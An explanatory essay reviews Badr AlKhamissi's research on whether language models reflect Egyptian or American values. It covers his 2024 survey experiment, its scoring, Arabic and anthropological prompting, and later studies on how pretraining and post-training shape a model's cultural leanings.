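# Badr AlKhamissi on whose values language models should reflect

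## Who AlKhamissi is and what he means by cultural alignment

Badr AlKhamissi is an Egyptian computer scientist who studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He and several co-authors have argued that these models lean toward the views of some populations more than others, largely because of the languages in their training data. They say developers need more balanced multilingual data for models to represent the plurality of human cultures. This argument is part of a wider debate about whose values language models should reflect. One model may serve people in both Cairo and California, who would often answer questions about religion or immigration differently. Its developers determine, deliberately or by default, which answers it tends to give.

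Culture is a secondary topic in AlKhamissi's research. The EPFL AI Center's *Our Fellows & Researchers* page lists him as a doctoral student at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, working with Antoine Bosselut and Martin Schrimpf at the intersection of language processing, machine learning and cognitive neuroscience. He previously worked at Meta, Sony and Microsoft. Much of his recent work treats language models as models of the brain. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), he and three co-authors searched 18 models for units that respond selectively to language, following the procedure neuroscientists use to locate language areas in people. Switching off those units badly damaged the models' performance on language tasks, while switching off random units did not. He has also written about restoring the vowel marks that Arabic writers usually leave out, and about identifying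 which country or province a short Arabic text comes from. In a 2022 paper on detecting hate speech, he and his co-authors noted that the task requires understanding social nuance, which differs between cultures.

Badr AlKhamissi makes his case about culture in two joint papers. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues, 2024) compares the answers of four models with those of survey respondents in Egypt and the United States. His co-authors were Muhammad ElNokrashy of Microsoft Egypt, Mona Diab of Carnegie Mellon University, and Mai AlKhamissi, an anthropologist then at Princeton. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) criticises the standard tests of a model's grasp of culture. Mai AlKhamissi and Yunze Xiao share the lead of that paper, and Badr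 AlKhamissi is the third of its four authors, so it is good evidence of what he is willing to endorse but weaker evidence of what he would stress himself.

AlKhamissi has also given a TEDx talk and written two blog posts about the visibility of Egyptian researchers. The posts do not discuss what values models hold. In *Egyptians in AI Research*, a 2023 post that introduced a website of the same name, he recalled growing up in Cairo believing that someone from a "third-world" country could consume such technology but never produce it. In *Egyptian Researchers in Computer Science* (2026), he reported that by January 2026 the site covered all of computer science and listed 262 people, and that others had built similar sites for Moroccans and Pakistanis.

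### Training, prompts and personas

A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together determine what text it predicts will follow a given text. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets these numbers. The model predicts each next token (a fragment of a word) in a huge collection of writing, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. Where many people in the collection write about religion or politics, the model can predict their next words well only by picking up regularities in what they write. It can pick up Egyptians' opinions this way without anyone entering them directly. AlKhamissi and his co-authors look to pretraining for the main source of a model's cultural leanings.

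*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model from a group of Swiss institutions. AlKhamissi was one of several dozen contributors. The model's pretraining collection held 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40 percent of it in languages other than English. The contributors included so many languages because, by their account, most models concentrate on one language or a few with plentiful text.

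After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and behave as its makers want. The Apertus team fine-tuned their model on example exchanges, then trained it toward preferred responses, handling controversial topics separately from ordinary ones in this second stage. Post-training can therefore change which opinions a model expresses, and the choices at this stage are more deliberate because somebody decides what counts as a good answer.

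A prompt is the text that a person gives the finished model. It affects only the response at hand and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. AlKhamissi and colleagues used prompts with a persona, meaning a description of one real survey respondent by region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. In one example, they ask the model to imagine that it is a married 46-year-old man from Fayoum, Egypt, who has higher education and considers himself lower middle class. They add that other people will read the answer and that the goal is to convince these readers it was chosen from this man's perspective. They then ask how society should be organised and give numbered options: radical change by revolutionary action, gradual reform, defence of the present society against subversion, or "don't know". The model has to reply with only a number. An Arabic version has the same content.

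### Culture, and the language that stands in for it

AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that anthropologists have produced hundreds of definitions of culture. They loosely describe it as the worldviews and belief systems in which human communities differ. To make the concept usable, they use Edward Tylor's 1871 definition of culture as an integrated body of knowledge, belief, art, morals, law, custom and other habits that the members of a society express. Any trace of these things in written records can then count as a "cultural trend" of the text. They call a model "culturally aligned" with a group of people in a given scenario if the views it expresses on some aspect of life agree with the group's.

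Under this definition, a model can be culturally aligned only with particular people on a particular topic. For example, its answers may match those of Egyptians on the importance of friends but not on elections.

They add a second view from anthropology, in which culture consists of patterns of behaviour that appear in language and elsewhere. They count language models among the agents in a society because models learn from what people write and people take up ideas from what models write. If that is right, a leaning in a widely used model can feed back into the culture it came from or spread into another. They do not measure this effect in the 2024 paper.

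In the 2026 paper, Mai AlKhamissi and colleagues take a considerably more demanding view of culture, describing it as dynamic, situated and contested rather than as a stable list of national traits. Their appendix runs from Franz Boas, who rejected any universal ranking of cultures, through Clifford Geertz, who saw culture as a web of meanings in need of interpretation, to Erving Goffman, who described social life as performance. By that standard, a survey captures rather little of a culture. They count the 2024 paper's prompting method among well-meant repairs that keep the "flawed premise" that survey data or clever prompts can distil a culture. Badr AlKhamissi has therefore co-authored a criticism of his own earlier method, and readers should not treat the Tylor-style definition as his final view.

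The 2024 experiment needed something simpler, because descriptions of the models' training data sort text by language, not culture. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore make two working assumptions: that a language can serve as a proxy for its dominant culture, and that a culture will most often produce its records and communications in one dominant language.

Together these support a causal story. Egyptians write down their views, mostly in Arabic, and a model pretrained on that text encodes some of those views in its parameters. An Arabic prompt then activates the part of the network that encodes them. If this story holds, a model should agree more with Egyptian respondents when prompted in Arabic, and more still when its pretraining included more Arabic. The survey experiment tests both predictions.

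AlKhamissi and his coauthors concede exceptions to each assumption. Several cultures may share one language, and outsiders then tend to give one of them most of the attention. The paper's example is French, in which writing from France gets more weight than writing from Senegal. People also do not always write in the language one would expect; Egyptians, for example, may express their opinions online in English.

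These exceptions seem to me larger for the chosen pair of countries than the brief treatment suggests.

Arabic is an official language in more than twenty countries, so a collection rich in Arabic may contain much more Saudi or Moroccan writing than Egyptian. English has the same problem on a bigger scale, because many people who have never lived in the United States write in it. If the Egyptians who write in English differ from those who write in Arabic, in schooling for instance, then the Arabic text lacks the opinions of a particular group of Egyptians.

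The Arabic prompts were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, which Egyptians do not use in daily conversation. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect that prompts in Egyptian dialect would bring a model's answers closer to those of Egyptians, provided the model had seen enough of the dialect in training, but they did not test this. They note that dialects also vary within Egypt and that there is no single Egyptian archetype, which is why they use individual personas instead of a national average. They also say their results are consistent with the assumption that a culture writes mainly in its native language online. This is weak support for the assumption, because they built the study on it and did not separately check who wrote the text.

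In a footnote, the authors recommend the phrase "cultural trends" over "biases", because "bias" usually has a negative connotation outside mathematics, and they consider that a bad default. They argue that a model that reflects a particular cultural inclination isn't necessarily dangerous or prone to stereotypes, since it is agreeing with the views of a specific population. This is sensible when, for example, an American wants an answer typical of Americans. The neutral phrase fits less well when a model gives the same population's views no matter who is asking, and the authors themselves use "Anglocentric bias" as the heading for their finding that all four models agree better with Americans than with Egyptians.

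### Reproducing a population's values and acting on them

In AI safety, "alignment" usually means getting a system to act as people intend, or as it ought to act. In the 2024 paper, "cultural alignment" means only how closely a model's answers match those of real respondents from a given population.

A model told to convince readers that a man from Fayoum picked the answer is impersonating him, and a high score means that the impersonation is accurate. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept this when they call the similarity between the two sets of answers a proxy for how much a model knows about a culture. But they define cultural alignment by the views a model expresses, which are easy to confuse with what it knows. Every prompt in the survey simulation includes a persona, so the scores don't directly measure how a model answers without one, which is how most people use a model.

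One of the survey questions asks for an opinion of government by religious law alone, without parties or elections. If a model correctly predicts the answer of a working-class man in Aswan, that shows it has some information about him. But no number of matching survey answers can settle whether the model should speak for or against such a government when a user asks for advice. Sociologists routinely predict opinions they do not share. A model could predict Egyptian respondents' answers perfectly and still give every user in Egypt the same advice it would give in California.

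AlKhamissi and his co-authors state their normative view most directly in their ethics statement. They write that language models have a large influence on other technologies, and that systems out of step with a culture's values "fail at serving the people they are supposed to help" and may even do harm. In the abstract, they also call for a more balanced multilingual pretraining dataset that would better represent the diversity of human experience.

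The ethics statement can be read modestly or ambitiously. On the modest reading, a model must understand the people it serves. Helping an Egyptian family write a letter of condolence, for example, requires knowledge of what such a letter normally contains. The experiment is directly relevant here because its scores roughly measure knowledge of a population. The ambitious reading requires a model to adopt its users' values and act on them. That would need an argument about what to do when respondents in the same country disagree, or when a majority's view would injure a minority, and the 2024 paper does not supply one. AlKhamissi and his co-authors do not say which reading they intend, although their talk of representing cultures fits the modest reading better.

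## The Egypt and United States experiment, and what it shows about training data

To test their causal explanation, AlKhamissi and his co-authors had language models answer questions from the World Values Survey that people in Egypt and the United States had already answered. The survey's questions are the same around the world and cover trust, politics, religion, security and migration. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2021 and has 259 questions. AlKhamissi and his colleagues picked 30 on which cultures might disagree, such as how important friends are in life, or whether freedom matters more than equality.

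The survey covered 1,200 people in Egypt and 2,596 in the United States. The team kept only respondents who had a counterpart in the other country of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status, which left 303 personas per country. Because of this matching, a difference between the two countries' scores can't come from one sample being older or richer. But the matching also left neither group representative of its country. For example, only 7 of the 303 personas have the lowest of the three education levels, while 125 have the highest.

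The team did not have the interviewers' exact wording, so they had ChatGPT write four paraphrases of each question from a short description. They machine-translated these into Arabic, and native speakers corrected the translations. Some of the English versions are so odd that we can learn little about any culture from a model's replies to them. One reads "Are you uncertain whether immigration in your country increases the crime rate?" Another asks whether the presence of neighbours of a different race is "not mentioned" in the neighbourhood, which looks like a leftover from the survey's answer codes.

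For each persona and each paraphrase, the model gave five answers, sampled with some randomness, and the most common one counted as its response. This gave 36,360 responses for each model, country and prompt language. The team then dropped every case in which the matched Egyptian and American had given the same answer, because those cases can't show whether a model distinguishes between the two countries.

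They ran the experiment in English and Arabic on four models, none newer than 2023. The largest is OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the team puts at 175 billion parameters. The other three have 13 billion each: Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat, AceGPT-Chat (an Arabic-focused model built on LLaMA-2), and the multilingual mT0-XXL. The paper describes their pretraining languages only in broad terms, such as "majority English".

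### Scoring the answers

Let y be the respondent's answer to a question and ŷ the model's. The hard score is the share of cases in which the two are identical:

hard = mean of 1(ŷ = y)

Here 1(ŷ = y) equals 1 when the answers match and 0 when they don't. The soft score gives partial credit on questions whose options have an order, such as a scale from "very important" to "not at all important". For a question with k options:

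error = |ŷ − y| / (k − 1)

soft = mean of (1 − error)

Suppose the model picks 2 on a five-point scale and the respondent picked 4. The hard score is 0 because the answers don't match. The soft score is 0.5 because the answers are 2 points apart out of a possible 4. If the options have no order, or the respondent said "don't know", the soft score is the same as the hard score. The paper multiplies both scores by 100.

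The soft score rewards cautious answers. A model that always chose 3 on a five-point scale would never be more than two steps off, so it would score at least 0.5 without knowing anything about the respondent. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers for all countries lay close together, near the centre of the scale on nearly every dimension of culture it measured. This complicates comparisons between countries, because if Egyptians choose the ends of a scale more often than Americans do, a model that stays near the middle will get a lower soft score for Egypt even if it favours neither country.

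### The gap between the two countries

The soft score averaged 47.16 for Egypt and 59.07 for the United States across the four models and both prompt languages. The hard score averaged 27.03 for Egypt and 33.78 for the United States.

| Model | Pretraining languages | Egypt (soft / hard) | United States (soft / hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Majority English | 48.61 / 25.99 | 64.86 / 39.29 |
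| LLaMA-2-Chat | Majority English | 46.31 / 24.48 | 63.10 / 36.72 |
| AceGPT-Chat | English, then Arabic | 47.82 / 29.72 | 52.83 / 27.69 |
| mT0-XXL | Multilingual | 45.92 / 27.93 | 55.48 / 31.40 |

The Egyptian scores are low in absolute terms. The four models' hard scores range from 24 to 30, while random guessing on a question with four options would give 25. That baseline is rough because the number of options varies, and leaving out the cases where both respondents agreed makes the test harder. The highest possible score is also unclear. Two married men of the same age and class in Fayoum will often disagree, so even a perfectly informed model could not reach 100 from six facts about a person.

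AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that all four models fit the American respondents significantly better than the Egyptian ones. This is true of the soft scores, but on the hard score AceGPT-Chat fits the Egyptian respondents better, with 29.72 for Egypt and 27.69 for the United States. They attribute the American lean largely to training data, but also mention design decisions guided by that data, including how developers split text into tokens and tune models to follow instructions. Separating these causes requires comparing models trained on different data, because the gap alone doesn't show which of them produced it.

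### LLaMA-2-Chat against AceGPT-Chat

The closest comparison is between LLaMA-2-Chat and AceGPT-Chat, which are the same size and derive from the same model. If training on Arabic data brings a model closer to Egyptians' views, AceGPT-Chat should match those views better than LLaMA-2-Chat does.

Adapting the model to Arabic text improves its fit with Egyptians, but only slightly on the soft score, which rises from 46.31 to 47.82. The American score falls from 63.10 to 52.83. The gap between the countries shrinks by almost 12 points, and more than 10 of those come from a worse fit with Americans. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the American score fell because the model lost some of its knowledge of American culture during the adaptation.

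The hard score supports their hypothesis better: the fit with Egyptians rises from 24.48 to 29.72, while the fit with Americans falls by 9 points. An appendix also includes scores that count the cases where both respondents agreed. In these scores, AceGPT-Chat's soft advantage for Egypt disappears (50.77 against 50.95 for LLaMA-2-Chat, averaged over the two languages), though a hard advantage of nearly 3 points remains. So Arabic training seems to have helped the model match the Egyptians' exact answers somewhat more often, without bringing its answers closer to theirs overall.

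Even this modest gain may not come from pretraining. AlKhamissi and his co-authors describe AceGPT-Chat as a further-trained LLaMA-2-Chat, but its developers, Huang, Yu and colleagues, report in *AceGPT, Localizing Large Language Models in Arabic* (2023) that they started from the base LLaMA-2 model, before Meta's post-training. They trained the 13-billion-parameter version on 6 billion tokens of Arabic and 4 billion of English, then did their own post-training. The two chat models therefore differ in their post-training as well as in their Arabic training text.

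AceGPT's post-training explicitly targeted local values. Huang and colleagues collected Arabic questions from Quora and had GPT-4 answer them in Arabic, because they had noticed that its answers change with the language. When asked whether a woman may confess her love to a man, GPT-4 replied in English that social norms had evolved, but in Arabic it discussed modesty and Islamic teaching. They also trained a reward model, a program that scores candidate replies, on GPT-4's preferences between pairs of answers, and then trained AceGPT to earn high scores from it. AceGPT was therefore trained partly on GPT-4's version of local values, although GPT-4's judgments correlated at 0.84 with human ones in a check of 800 examples.

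The developers' tests help separate the effects of the training stages. They used over 8,000 yes-or-no questions about Arab culture and values, written by GPT-3.5. In the 13-billion-parameter model, extra pretraining raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy out of 100) from 65.67 to 76.23, while the reward stage added only 0.84. This supports AlKhamissi's emphasis on pretraining, at least for the model he used. In the 7-billion-parameter version, however, the reward stage added 27 points. The questions also cover Arab culture in general, so a model could answer them well and still be poor at predicting what a particular Egyptian told an interviewer.

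The other test of data composition is mT0-XXL, which has the most balanced language mix of the four models and so, by the authors' hypothesis, should do well on Egypt. It has the lowest Egyptian soft score, but its hard score of 27.93 beats those of GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat. AlKhamissi and colleagues suspect the "curse of multilinguality": a model of fixed size has limited capacity, so beyond some point each added language leaves less room for the others. Their evidence is that mT0-XXL fits Americans worse in English than in Arabic. They may be right, but mT0-XXL also differs from the LLaMA models in architecture and instruction data, either of which could lower its scores. If their explanation is right, more balanced data leaves less capacity for some languages unless the model also grows.

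AlKhamissi and his co-authors acknowledge that they don't know which sources, domains or dialects went into many of the models, including GPT-3.5. They also predicted that a model trained only on Arabic would fit Egyptians better than an English one of the same size, but they couldn't test this because they found no Arabic-only model that could follow their instructions. A clean test would use one architecture, vary only the share of Arabic in pretraining, and give every version the same post-training.

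### How stable the answers are

A survey score means little if the model's answers change with the wording, so AlKhamissi and colleagues compared each model's responses to four paraphrases of each question. Their consistency score is 100 if all four responses agree, 67 if three do, and 0 if all differ. In English, GPT-3.5 averaged 84.17, LLaMA-2-Chat 79.15, mT0-XXL 72.69 and AceGPT-Chat 61.84. On average, fewer than three of AceGPT-Chat's four responses matched, although the persona was the same and the paraphrases were meant to be equivalent.

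This suggests that erratic answers, rather than better knowledge of Egypt, could explain the narrower gap in AceGPT-Chat and mT0-XXL. The four models rank in the same order on consistency as on their fit with Americans, by either score. A model that answered at random would fit both countries about equally badly, so erratic answers can shrink the gap. Four models are too few to settle the matter. Noise also can't fully explain AceGPT-Chat's results, because it fitted Egyptians better in Arabic and Americans better in English, a pattern that random answers would not produce.

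Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, changed the format of the questions, whereas the paraphrases had changed only the wording. They gave five newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions for which they had survey answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the full text of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation of the countries' answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

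The order of the options matters in the Egyptian experiment because the models had to reply with a number from a list. If a model favours options near the top, its answers will seem closer to those of whichever population prefers those options. AlKhamissi and his co-authors report no test of option order, so it could account for part of the models' lean towards American answers. To explain a gap of 12 points, the order would have to favour American answers across many questions, which seems unlikely but is easy to check.

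Khan and colleagues also tried to steer models toward particular countries with a prompt adapted from the 2024 paper. The models' answers were about six times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. With an automatically optimised prompt, they were about twice as far. By this measure, people in any of the other countries were a better guide to a nation's opinions than a model told to represent it. Some of that distance may come from the method, since a national average tends to fall in the middle of a scale while a model has to pick a whole option. AlKhamissi's comparison with individual respondents avoids this problem. Khan and colleagues say their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid, and they recommend that researchers register their experiments in advance and try to break their own findings.

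Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) write in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* that direct survey questions often produce neutral or safety-trained replies. They turned survey items into practical dilemmas and read the model's preference from the probabilities it assigned to each choice. The 2024 experiment limited evasive answers by assigning the model a persona and requiring a single number.

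These problems affect small differences much more than large ones. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat fit Americans better by 12 to 17 points on both scores, and they are also the two most consistent models. The 1.5-point rise in AceGPT-Chat's soft score for Egypt is too small to support any conclusion about training data, especially as the paper gives no margins of error.

### Where cultural leanings arise

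Later researchers have looked more directly for the source of models' cultural leanings, by examining training data or by stopping training partway to see what has changed.

*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) partly supports AlKhamissi's emphasis on pretraining. Li, Goel and colleagues had OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining text is public, write about food and clothing in 110 cultures, then traced its output back to that text. The model produced more culture-specific items for cultures that appear often in the text, and none for some that appear rarely. It also tended to name extremely common items regardless of the culture. AlKhamissi and his co-authors could only infer this kind of link between data and output, though the link here concerns dishes and garments, which are easier to trace than opinions.

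For Arabic, the quantity of data is only part of the problem. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, used parallel Arabic and English texts to test how well models recognise names, places, foods and other items from Arab and Western culture. When Llama 3.3 picked out place names in Arabic texts, it was right 95.59 percent of the time for Western places and 80.66 percent for Arab ones. In English, the gap was much smaller (99.89 against 98.58 percent).

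Scarcity can't explain this, because the models did badly on some of the most frequent Arab items. Naous and Xu found that many of these are ordinary words with a second meaning. The name of the dish makloube, for example, is also the Arabic for "flipped", while "lasagna" has only one meaning in either language. The models also did badly on items spelled like common words in Persian, Urdu or other languages written in Arabic script. Models whose vocabularies held very many Arabic tokens did worse, since a large vocabulary tends to store a word with several meanings as a single token. More Arabic text would not necessarily fix these problems. However, recognising a place name is very different from predicting an opinion on immigration, so these results qualify AlKhamissi's account without refuting it.

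Other studies give post-training a larger role. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) took four pretrained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and asked them 550 questions on contested topics at intervals during post-training. GPT-4o classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning on example exchanges changed the models' stances early and sometimes sharply. When the team fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks, hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15.

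A later stage, in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, changed little because the two replies in standard datasets usually express nearly the same values. Bhatia and colleagues did not measure what pretraining contributes, but their result makes the comparison of LLaMA-2-Chat with AceGPT-Chat harder to interpret, since the two models learned from different example exchanges.

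Post-training can also exaggerate a lean in its data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers from pairs of American groups that differed by party, education or religion. They varied the share of answers reflecting one group's majority view from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. On the questions covered in training, the models came to favour the larger side by more than its share of the data. The effect was weaker when the models reasoned before answering. In one Llama model, further fine-tuning on balanced examples removed a lean toward either party, however strong. But Liu and colleagues had created that lean through fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that balanced examples would remove a lean from pretraining. The study also compared groups within the United States rather than different countries.

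The language of post-training also matters, but not always for the better. Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared LLaMA-2-Chat with a version fine-tuned on Chinese conversations. The Chinese version said it was "very proud" of every nationality it was told to adopt. The English version gave no answer for China or the Arab countries and answered "not very proud" for the United States. But the Chinese version also said that a Chinese person is "never" happy, which doesn't suggest a better understanding of China. In a separate test, GPT-4 ranked the United States wrongly on all six cultural dimensions and did best on China. This measure is coarse because it ranks only three regions, but the result doesn't fit a simple bias toward the United States.

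*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) treats instruction tuning as a more plausible source of a model's values than pretraining, on the grounds that web data is too vast and varied for developers to have manipulated it substantially. That rules out deliberate bias in pretraining, but a collection that is mostly English because the web is mostly English would be enough to support AlKhamissi's claim.

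Much of this disagreement may come from measuring different things. Bhatia and colleagues asked their questions without a persona, so they measured the stance a model takes by default, which a modest amount of fine-tuning can change. In the 2024 experiment, a model had to imitate a particular Egyptian. To do that it needs information about Egyptians, most of which it probably has to learn in pretraining.

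The data at each stage fit this division. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million samples from public datasets by whether they had cultural content. Cultural samples made up 65 percent of a multilingual pretraining collection, 12 percent of a set of instructions, 18 percent of a set used to train models on preferences, and under 1 percent of a set that teaches reasoning. The labels are rough, since human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural, but the drop after pretraining is too large for such disagreement to explain. Sahu and colleagues warn that the later stages, which emphasize mathematics and code, may cause a model to lose cultural knowledge it had learned. If so, a developer who balances only the pretraining data could lose part of the benefit before the model is released.

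## What prompting can do, and the case for more balanced data

A developer who wants a model to represent Egyptians better can change what the model learns or how people question it. AlKhamissi and his co-authors recommend both. In their 2024 paper, they call for more balanced multilingual pretraining data and introduce a new prompting method.

AlKhamissi and colleagues connect prompting and more balanced data by arguing that pretraining stores a culture's views and the language of the prompt activates them. They add that models transfer knowledge poorly between languages, especially those with different scripts, such as Arabic and English. On this account, an Arabic prompt can bring out Egyptian views that an English prompt misses, but only if the model learned those views in training.

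They did not look inside the models to check the activation step. For that step, they cite work by Negar Foroutan and colleagues on "language-neutral" sub-networks, which are parts of a model that several languages share. If much of a model's knowledge sits in shared parts, the language of the prompt should matter less than the argument requires. The evidence in the 2024 paper is indirect because it comes from how the scores change when the same personas answer in a different language.

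### Asking in Arabic instead of English

The table gives each model's soft and hard scores by prompt language.

| Model | Egypt, English prompt | Egypt, Arabic prompt | US, English prompt | US, Arabic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.08 / 23.42 | 50.15 / 28.56 | 65.95 / 40.22 | 63.77 / 38.36 |
| AceGPT-Chat | 46.15 / 28.83 | 49.49 / 30.60 | 54.55 / 29.94 | 51.12 / 25.45 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 47.95 / 25.61 | 44.67 / 23.34 | 63.90 / 37.40 | 62.29 / 36.03 |
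| mT0-XXL | 45.16 / 28.75 | 46.69 / 27.10 | 53.20 / 28.30 | 57.75 / 34.51 |

Arabic prompts brought GPT-3.5 and AceGPT-Chat about three points closer to the Egyptian respondents on the soft score, and moved LLaMA-2-Chat about three points further away. For mT0-XXL the soft score rose while the hard score fell. For Egypt, the paper's claim in its abstract that models align better with a culture when prompted in its dominant language holds on both scores for only two of the four models.

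GPT-3.5's improvement came from three of the survey's seven themes (social values, political interest and security), which account for 14 of the 30 questions. It also depends on leaving out the cases where the matched Egyptian and American agreed. With those cases included, prompting in Arabic raises GPT-3.5's soft score for Egypt by only 0.76 points, though AceGPT-Chat still gains more than three. Even in Arabic, GPT-3.5 fits the Americans better than the Egyptians by almost 14 points.

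The LLaMA-2-Chat result matters most to the argument because it shows that an Arabic prompt is not always enough to make a model answer more like an Egyptian. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of Arabic in the model's pretraining, which left it without the knowledge the prompt was meant to draw on. The results for AceGPT-Chat, a model from the same LLaMA-2 family with further training on Arabic, support this explanation. When both models answered in Arabic, AceGPT-Chat matched the Egyptians better by 4.8 points on the soft score and 7.3 on the hard score. In English, its soft score was 1.8 points lower than LLaMA-2-Chat's. The small average gain reported in the previous section does not show this difference between the languages.

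A simpler explanation is that LLaMA-2-Chat processes Arabic poorly, which would make its answers worse whichever nationality it was prompted to represent. Its fit with Americans also fell in Arabic, by 1.6 points, and its answers to paraphrases were less consistent (73.87 against 79.15 in English), while AceGPT-Chat became more consistent in Arabic. The Egyptian score fell twice as far as the American one, so weak Arabic may not explain everything. But the experiment didn't test Arabic comprehension, so it can't separate a lack of language skill from a lack of cultural knowledge. More Arabic text would presumably help with either.

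### Anthropological prompting

The prompting method borrows from ethnographic fieldwork, in which an anthropologist lives among people for a long time to understand them. AlKhamissi and colleagues give the model seven considerations before it answers as a persona. The first is that insiders and outsiders think about a question differently, which anthropologists call emic and etic perspectives. The next three are cultural context (such as language, home and kinship networks), individual values and personal experience, and socioeconomic background. The last three are cultural relativism, the principle that no culture ranks above another; space and time, meaning a person's place and age; and nuance, because people respond to the exact phrasing of a question. The model then writes a paragraph of reasoning from these considerations and picks an option.

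They tried the method on GPT-3.5 in English, with the Egyptian personas and one paraphrase of each question. The soft score rose from 48.34 to 51.02 and the hard score from 24.43 to 28.38. The new method scored higher using a single answer, even though the ordinary method took the most common of five, which should have made it more reliable.

These gains are small compared with the gap. GPT-3.5's soft score for Americans in English is 65.95, so the method closes about 15 percent of the gap on that score and about a quarter on the hard score. Both estimates assume that the American score would stay the same under the new method, but the paper doesn't report that result. If writing out its reasoning also helped GPT-3.5 imitate Americans, the gap may not have narrowed at all.

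The comparison also lacks a control for reasoning. In the baseline, the model had to reply with only a number, whereas anthropological prompting both supplied the framework and let the model reason before it answered. A third condition, in which the model reasoned about the persona without the framework, would show whether the seven considerations contribute anything. Without it, the result is equally good evidence that reasoning alone helps.

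It also seems to weaken the activation argument, which holds that the language of the prompt unlocks the model's knowledge. With an Arabic prompt and no framework, GPT-3.5 scored 50.15 and 28.56, almost exactly what it scored with anthropological prompting in English. Apparently, giving the model room to reason in English drew out about as much of its knowledge about Egyptians as prompting it in Arabic did. The result is still consistent with the claim that training data limits what prompting can achieve.

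### Naming the country or switching the language

Every persona in the 2024 experiment named a country, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of the prompt's language. In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Rigouts Terryn and Bulté separated the effect of language from that of naming a country. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, 63 questions from the World Values Survey and a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede, who scored countries on dimensions such as individualism. They paired eleven countries with eleven languages and collected 332,640 answers.

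In one condition they asked in the local language for the view of "a human". In another they named the culture in the local language, and in a third they named it in English. They then checked whether the models' answers varied between countries as people's do, with a correlation of 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 no relation. On the World Values Survey questions, the average correlation was 0.23 with the local language alone, 0.38 with the culture named in the local language, and 0.44 with the culture named in English. On Hofstede's dimensions the figures were 0.10, 0.28 and 0.53.

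Switching the language changed the models' answers about as much as naming a culture did, but the changes corresponded little to how people in those countries differ. When the models answered in Arabic with no culture named, their answers correlated at 0.26 with Egyptians' answers and at 0.69 with Americans'. Naming the culture in Arabic changed the figures to 0.41 and 0.53, and naming it in English raised the Egyptian figure to 0.48. The Egyptian figures are based on fewer questions than the American ones because the survey did not ask Egyptians about homosexuality, prostitution, casual sex or sex before marriage.

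The strongest evidence against using the prompt's language as a stand-in for culture comes from Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study of eleven countries. GPT-3.5, which gained from Arabic prompts in AlKhamissi and colleagues' 2024 experiment, did no better in local languages than in English once the prompt named the culture (0.35 against 0.37 on the World Values Survey questions). The two studies measured different things, since the 2024 experiment compared individuals and the eleven-country study compared national averages. Still, anyone who wants a model to answer as an Egyptian would apparently do better to say so in English than to rely on Arabic.

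Naming a culture in a prompt can also produce stereotypes. When asked about an ideal job from a Dutch perspective, Google's Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Meta's Llama began several of its answers as a Russian with "Comrade". Such answers vary with the country, but they are closer to caricature than to what its people think.

A newer study, *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026), compares Arabic and English more directly. Asseri and Asseri tested JEV, a model released by TypeSafe AI in September 2026 that returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. They gave it Hofstede's 24 questions with 12 Saudi personas and 12 American ones matched by age and gender, and collected 288,000 answers. They used the difference between the two countries' published Hofstede scores as a benchmark. Switching from American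 to Saudi personas moved the answers in the expected direction by 87 percent of that difference in English and 62 percent in Arabic.

They swapped the languages of the prompt's two parts and traced most of the loss to the language of the questions. An Arabic question reduced the movement by 29.5 percentage points, while an Arabic description of the persona reduced it by only 3.9. In English, for example, the Saudi personas agreed more strongly than the American ones that nobody should break an organisation's rules, but in Arabic the two groups answered alike. Without a persona, Arabic did not bring JEV any closer to its Saudi personas.

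TypeSafe AI trained JEV mainly on English, so AlKhamissi could reasonably treat this as another case like LLaMA-2-Chat, in which a model that learned little from Arabic gains little from using it. But Asseri and Asseri used only one Arabic translation, so they can't tell whether the language or that translation weakened the contrast. JEV was also inaccurate, despite high movement in the right direction. In both languages, the overall pattern of differences missed the benchmark by about 60 percent of the benchmark's size, mainly because JEV rated Saudis as less oriented to the long term than Americans, while Hofstede's scores rate them as slightly more so.

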